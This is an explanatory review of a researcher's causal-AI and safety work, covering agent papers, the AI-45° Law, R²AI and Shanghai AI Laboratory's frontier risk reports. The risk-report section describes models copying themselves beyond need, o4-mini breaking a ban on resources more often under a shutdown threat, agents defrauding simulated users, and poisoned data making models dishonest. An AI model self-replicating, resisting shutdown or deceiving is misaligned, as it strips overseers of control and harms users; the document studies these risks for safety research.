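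Wang and colleagues then classified 71% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs and 35% of Mini-o3's as "Calling Without Looking", meaning that either the model was already almost certain of the right answer before its first crop or no crop helped noticeably. In a smaller group, "Looking Without Planning", crops helped but the model kept cropping for too long. Only 21% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs and 45% of Mini-o3's counted as "calibrated", and these accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy.

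That last gain in accuracy is partly built into the definition, because a run counts as calibrated only if it includes a crop that moved the model towards the right answer. The comparison of real and random crops doesn't have this problem and is the stronger evidence.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from training that rewards only the final answer, since a useless crop then gets the same reward as a useful one. They did not test this by training models with different rewards. They also studied only cropping, and only in open models, because measuring the effect of a single crop requires access to a model's internal probabilities.

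### From Minecraft to forecasting

In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) built an agent that tests its causal beliefs by experiment in Minecraft, a video game where players collect materials and combine them into tools for getting better materials. They presented the work at ICLR in 2025.

ADAM starts with no information about what its actions do, and even their names are replaced by letters. It tries an action several times and records which items it used up and which it gained. A language model then proposes possible causes, for example that making planks requires a log and a crafting table. ADAM first checks that these two items are enough. It then tries without the log, gets no planks, and keeps the arrow from log to planks in its causal graph. When it tries without the table, it still gets planks, so it deletes the arrow from table to planks.

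ADAM obtained diamonds 2.2 times as fast as the best earlier agent. Yu and Lu then changed the game's recipes, so that language models' training data about Minecraft was no longer accurate. ADAM still obtained diamonds, while the other agents got no further than raw iron, which ADAM found 4.6 times as fast as the best of them. This is a convincing test, because an agent that relied on memorised recipes could not pass it. But Minecraft suits the method unusually well, because the program can restart the game with any set of items.

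*CAUPROPHET* (Wu and Lu, late 2026) describes an agent for problems in which experiments are often impossible. The agent has two kinds of memory. "Causal Cognition" is a long-term store of causal claims, each with its conditions, its time scale, and the evidence for and against it. "Causal Belief" is a working model of the current task, which the agent builds from relevant claims in the store and from new evidence. Afterwards, the agent saves whatever might be useful again.

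Each claim in the store's causal graph has a score L, which the agent converts into a probability p:

L = h + (weights of supporting evidence) − (weights of contrary evidence)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The starting value h is 0.25, 0.75 or 1.25, depending on how confident the agent was in the original hypothesis. Each piece of evidence has a weight of 0.5, 1 or 2, for low, medium or high confidence.

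In an invented example, the agent has a medium-confidence hypothesis that evening coffee shortens sleep. One task gives it strong support, another weak support, and a third medium-strength evidence against it. Then L = 0.75 + 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.25, and p is about 90%. If a fourth task gives strong evidence against the hypothesis, L falls to 0.25 and p to 56%. One more piece of weak contrary evidence would take L below zero, and the agent would stop following that link when it searches its graph.

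The formula is a simplified version of Bayes' rule. A weight of 2 treats the evidence as about seven times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The formula assumes that each piece of evidence is independent, so a news report used in two tasks would count twice. Each task can contribute only one piece of evidence per claim, so repetition within a task can't raise the agent's confidence. But the formula can't correct a weight that the language model has set badly.

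To test forecasting, Wu and Lu replayed the news from 29 December 2025 to 14 January 2026 and had agents predict the answers to 24 questions day by day. Before the events were settled, CauProphet's top answer was right 28.6% of the time, compared with 21.3% for ReAct, a standard agent using the same language model. That difference amounts to fewer than two of the 24 questions. On the day each question was settled, CauProphet, ReAct and a third agent all scored 29.2%, or seven out of 24, so any advantage lay in reaching some right answers earlier. CauProphet began with memories from previous work, and Wu and Lu did not run this test without them, so the results don't show how much the causal memory contributed.

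They report a larger-sounding gain in finance, where agents wrote formulas to rank Chinese stocks by expected next-day return. CauProphet's average correlation with the actual ranking was 25.4% higher than that of an agent with ordinary text notes. Nearly all of the gain came from the second half of 2016, when the other agent's formula failed badly. Without that half-year, the two performed almost equally well on formulas using prices, and the agent with text notes did slightly better on formulas using only trading volume.

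The clearest evidence that CauProphet's causal parts help comes from a simulated drone game. In one scenario, 86% of its drones survived, compared with 79% when Wu and Lu removed CauProphet's memory and its tool for comparing explanations, and 73% when they removed all its causal abilities. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the results varied a good deal between runs.

Wu and Lu also published four forecasts that CauProphet had made before the outcomes were known, this time using Claude Opus 5.5 as its language model. CauProphet gave the Democrats an 87% chance of winning the US House of Representatives and Australian interest rates an 88% chance of rising, and both happened. It predicted China's consumer price inflation exactly, at 0.7%. It gave a 75% chance that Chinese factory-gate prices would be at least 5% higher than a year earlier. They rose by 5.7%, above the range it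 had estimated.

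## Safety work and public positions, 2024 to 2026

Lu has worked on AI safety alongside causality since 2024. In December of that year he gave his affiliation as the Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI, part of Shanghai AI Laboratory. His latest known title, from April 2025, is "Lead of Safe AI".

His frequent co-authors on safety include Yingchun Wang, Chao Yang and Bowen Zhou, who also works at Tsinghua University. Yang's home page, *Chao Yang*, describes him as the leader of a research group on large-model safety and a former postdoctoral fellow under Yu Qiao. In February 2026, dblp listed eight papers co-written by Lu and Yang.

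In *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (2025), Yuanfu Wang and colleagues, including Yang and Lu, trained a language model against a second program that kept rewriting prompts to provoke harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers fell from 5.88% to 0.43%, while the model's score on a general conversation test fell from 6.78 to 6.59. Further training on harmless-looking data can weaken a model's safety training, and *DataShield* (2026), by Zefeng Wu, Lu and others, presents a way to find the examples responsible so that developers can remove them.

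### Testing for self-consciousness

In October 2024, Lu's causal group asked in *From Imitation to Introspection* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) whether language models are becoming self-conscious. They took their definition from a 2017 proposal by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues. Under this definition, a self-conscious model can make information available for recall, decisions and reports, and can monitor its own computations. The definition does not address whether the model has experiences.

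Chen and colleagues divided the first of these abilities into four concepts (situational awareness, sequential planning, belief and intention) and the second into six (self-reflection, self-improvement, harm, deception, "known knowns" and "known unknowns"). They chose the concepts with safety in mind, since a model that can detect that it is being tested might hide what it can do.

They defined each one using structural causal games, which are structural causal models with players added. Some variables are a player's decisions and others are its payoffs. This let them define a mental term by comparing what a model does with what it would do if it were told something. Suppose a travel program books a train. It would still have booked the train if told that the airport was closed, but would have booked a flight if told that it was open. Under the definition, the program believes that the airport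 is closed. One player deceives another about a statement if the statement is false, the first player doesn't believe it, the second does, and the first intended the second to act as it did.

The definition of situational awareness works less well. A model counts as aware of its situation if it acts as it would if someone had described the situation to it. But a program that always gives the same answer also meets this condition. The definition of belief avoids the problem by requiring that the information change how the model acts.

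The tests are less strict than the definitions. For deception, the group adapted TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. A model can repeat a misconception without meaning to deceive. The questions on intention came from a benchmark about what online shoppers want, so they concern the shoppers' intentions rather than the model's.

The experiment had four stages:

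1. **Quantification.** Ten models answered questions on all ten concepts. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, beat a guessing baseline of 50% by 26.5 points. On known unknowns, where the right response is often to admit ignorance, scores ran from 23.4% to 83.3%.
2. **Representation.** The group trained simple classifiers to read the activity inside four models and tell whether the model had been shown a right or a wrong answer. For most concepts this worked best in the middle layers.
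3. **Manipulation.** They pushed the activity in three models towards the pattern for right answers. Small pushes sometimes helped, but strong ones usually did damage, and the largest model was the most stable.
4. **Acquisition.** Further training of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on belief, and separately on planning, raised its accuracy. The activity changed most in the last three layers.

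Chen and colleagues concluded that models are in the "early stages" of developing self-consciousness. The results support a narrower conclusion, that the models had some of the skills on the list and that training improved two of them. In the second stage, a model's activity differed between right and wrong answers, which could also happen with questions about geography.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers inserted a known concept into a model's internal activity and checked whether the model's reports about itself changed accordingly. The paper reports a limited, functional form of introspection, strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both newer than any model in the 2024 study.

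### The AI-45° Law

Two months after the self-consciousness study, Lu co-wrote *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind much of the laboratory's later safety work. The paper argued that AI's capabilities were growing much faster than its safety. It called the result "crippled AI", meaning systems that are powerful but fragile because developers add protections only after finding weaknesses, usually one at a time.

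Their remedy is a principle, drawn as a diagram with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. Ideally the two advance at the same rate, along a 45° line. Systems with high capability and low safety fall into the lower right, where "red lines" mark irreversible and catastrophic outcomes. Yang and colleagues took five of these red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks, and deception.

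A "yellow line" gives earlier warning. Models below it need only basic testing, while those above it need stricter checks. Yang and colleagues meant this to extend existing company policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. They define the line in the text by a model's capabilities alone, but in the diagram a model's position also depends on its safety.

They proposed the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI to put the law into practice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. The scheme matches three layers of safety techniques to the rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation.

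| Layer | Pearl's rung | Main techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Alignment | Association | Training on examples of good answers; "unlearning", which removes the influence of unwanted data |
| Intervenable | Intervention | Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback; controlled text generation; mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network by changing its internal parts |
| Reflectable | Counterfactual | Models that reflect on their values; world models, which predict the effects of actions; counterfactual explanations of decisions |

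A second scale has five levels of trustworthiness, and the higher levels rely more on the Reflectable Layer:

1. Perception: the system gathers and interprets data accurately.
2. Reasoning: people can follow and check its steps.
3. Decision-making: its choices fit human values, especially when it acts in the physical world.
4. Autonomy: it regulates and corrects itself when working alone.
5. Collaboration: it works reliably with people and other AI systems.

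Yang and colleagues placed the Llama, Qwen and InternLM models of the time in the first layer, or the second if their training included human feedback, but only at the first level of trustworthiness. They placed OpenAI's o1-preview at the second level of trustworthiness and in a basic form of the third layer, because it reviewed safety policies while reasoning. They based these placements on the techniques developers used and did not measure how safely the models behaved.

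### What the angle and the ladder can bear

Safety and capability have no common unit, so the angle depends on how each is measured. Suppose a new model raises its score on a capability test from 60% to 80%, and the share of harmful requests it refuses rises from 90% to 95%. In percentage points, capability rose by 20 and safety by 5, which gives a line at about 14°. But errors on the capability test fell from 40% to 20% and failures to refuse fell from 10% to 5%. Both halved, so measured by the proportional drop in errors, the same model is exactly on the 45° line.

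If safety is already far behind capability, as Yang and colleagues believe, advancing both at the same rate preserves the gap. Getting back to the line requires faster progress on safety or slower progress on capability, and they set no schedule for either.

They did present the law as a guiding principle in a position paper. They allowed departures from the line "within a defined range" but did not define it, and they promised to validate the framework empirically in future work. Despite the objection about units, the law still works as a rule of thumb that safety should keep up with capability. But a developer can't use it to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release. That decision requires specific tests and thresholds, so the yellow and red lines are the more useful part of the proposal.

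The match with Pearl's ladder is an analogy. His rungs are separate because knowledge from a lower one is generally not enough to answer questions on a higher one. The office worker, for example, can't use her diary to separate the effect of coffee from that of deadlines, however long she keeps it. The three layers aren't separated in this way. A developer can train a model on examples of reflective reasoning, using a bottom-layer technique to produce top-layer behaviour. Also, in mechanistic interpretability the researcher intervenes and learns from the result, while in the top layer the model considers what might have happened. The ladder is a reasonable way to sort techniques, but it doesn't show that the higher ones make a model safer.

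### SafeWork-R1 and R²AI

The laboratory applied the law in SafeWork-R1, a model that handles images and text. Its developers used reinforcement learning with several automatic checkers, and *SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports improvements in safety and general reasoning. This is evidence that the two need not conflict, but not that they should advance at equal rates. Lu's list of papers on dblp does not include the paper.

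In 2025, Lu co-wrote the position paper *R²AI* with Sun, Wang and colleagues. The title stands for "resistant and resilient AI", meaning AI that withstands known threats and recovers from unforeseen ones. The paper contrasts "Make AI Safe", which adds protections to a finished model, with "Make Safe AI", which builds safety in from the start. Lu's practical work on adversarial training belongs largely to the first approach.

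Sun and colleagues restated the law to warn against both staying below the line for long, which risks catastrophe, and rising above it, which "may unnecessarily stall innovation". They also included a chart on which leading models score much higher on capability than on safety. But the two scores come from different tests, and an easier safety test would shrink the gap without making any model safer.

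They proposed that safety should develop as an immune system does, through continual exposure to threats. A fast model responds in real time and a slow one checks its reasoning. A "safety wind tunnel" subjects the system to simulated attacks, and contact with realistic environments exposes further weaknesses. The case for long-term safety has the form of a mathematical induction:

1. Verify that the first system is within a safety margin.
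2. Make sure that each upgrade of a safe system stays within the margin.
3. Repeat the second step as capability grows.

The second step is critical because even if each upgrade had an independent 99% chance of staying safe, the chance of getting through 100 upgrades without a failure would be only 37%. Sun and colleagues therefore added a procedure to halt a system that leaves the margin and rebuild it from verified parts. The procedure works only if someone detects the failure in time and can still reverse it, and the researchers acknowledge that a single catastrophic failure could be irreversible.

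The paper extends the three-layer ladder to five levels: alignment, intervention, imitated reflection, self-improving reflection and mathematically verified reflection. At the third level, a model learns from proven safe behaviour to anticipate risks and reason about counterfactuals, which keeps reflection linked to the top rung of Pearl's ladder.

Sun and colleagues argue that AI should learn to form safe goals of its own under continual supervision, because such goals could keep its behaviour consistent in new situations. This is the paper's most contestable position. Some researchers would avoid building AI systems that set their own goals, and Sun and colleagues accept that combining intelligence, the power to act and self-made goals is dangerous.

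### The laboratory's risk reports

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models for seven kinds of severe risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) cited the AI-45° Law as its guide and sorted models into green, yellow and red zones. Green allows routine release, yellow calls for stronger precautions, and red means suspending development or release.

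No model reached a red zone. All were in the green zone for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research, and most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Several reasoning models were also yellow for self-replication or deception. The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models on biological and chemical risks.

One experiment put a model in charge of an online service running on a cluster of computers. When demand rose, the model could start copies of itself, and three running copies were enough. Another experiment simulated a social network on which ten malicious AI agents tried to defraud 100 ordinary users, also played by AI. The table shows four models' results as percentages.

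| Model | Trials with more copies than needed | Simulated users defrauded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 100 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 2 |

These results are hard to show on a diagram with a single safety axis. Qwen looks dangerous in the first test and safe in the second, while Claude shows the reverse. Llama looks safe in both, but it never managed to start a copy. The safety score for fraud is one minus the share of users defrauded, so a model can earn a high score by being bad at fraud. A more capable model then scores lower unless it refuses or holds back, so some of the conflict between capability and safety comes from how safety is measured. For self-replication, the laboratory found no simple relation between capability and risk.

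The laboratory also told some models not to use the cluster's resources, then added a threat to shut them down if they failed. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 90% of trials without the ban, 20% with it, and 30% with both the ban and the threat. The laboratory suggested that the model broke the rule more readily when its survival was at stake, but each figure comes from ten trials, so the increase from 20% to 30% is a single run.

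Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in February 2026 to cover newer models and five of the seven risks. They found that making 1% to 5% of the training data misleading was enough to make models dishonest on unrelated subjects. Among the remedies they tested, one training method cut the shift in models' opinions under persuasion by up to 62%, but reminding agents about safety gave only superficial protection against bad habits they had picked up while working.

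Dblp lists Lu as one of 36 authors of the first report. He was also one of the second report's 21 authors, but not one of its three leaders. Both reports are better evidence of the laboratory's position than of his own. In July 2026 the laboratory and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI released version 2.0 of the underlying framework. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites it.

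### International statements

In April 2025, Lu co-authored a paper that made more specific demands of AI companies. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) discusses what developers should do before AI systems take over much of AI research. It came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and Isabella Duan of the Safe AI Forum were the core authors, and Lu was one of 11 other authors.

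They set two thresholds. A company reaches the first when giving up AI agents in its software research would cost it more productivity than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, it should:

- thoroughly understand how its systems are trained, tested and judged to be safe
- be able to detect agents seriously misusing its computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs

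The second threshold is the point at which agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, such as designing weapons that could kill tens of millions of people. They would need to do so with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run. By then, the company should also:

- promptly tell its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research
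- have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing its critical software

The thresholds are not binding, and Clymer and colleagues described them as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They also advised developers not to let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. This advice is in tension with *R²AI*, a paper Lu co-wrote five months later, which gives AI models a large role in checking and improving safety.

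*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) is broader and commits its contributors to less. It grew out of a conference on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It groups technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release, and it leaves out policy research. It also argues that rival companies and countries can share some safety work without giving up much competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety information.

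Lu is listed as an individual contributor, which means he took part in his own capacity and not on behalf of his employer. In that respect the document is closer to a personal endorsement than the laboratory's reports are. But it synthesizes points of broad agreement, so his name on it doesn't show which priorities he would put first.

The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026), notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, and that new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. It adds a fourth research area, preparing society for failures and misuse. Zhou was on the steering committee and four other members of the laboratory contributed, but Lu is not listed as a contributor.
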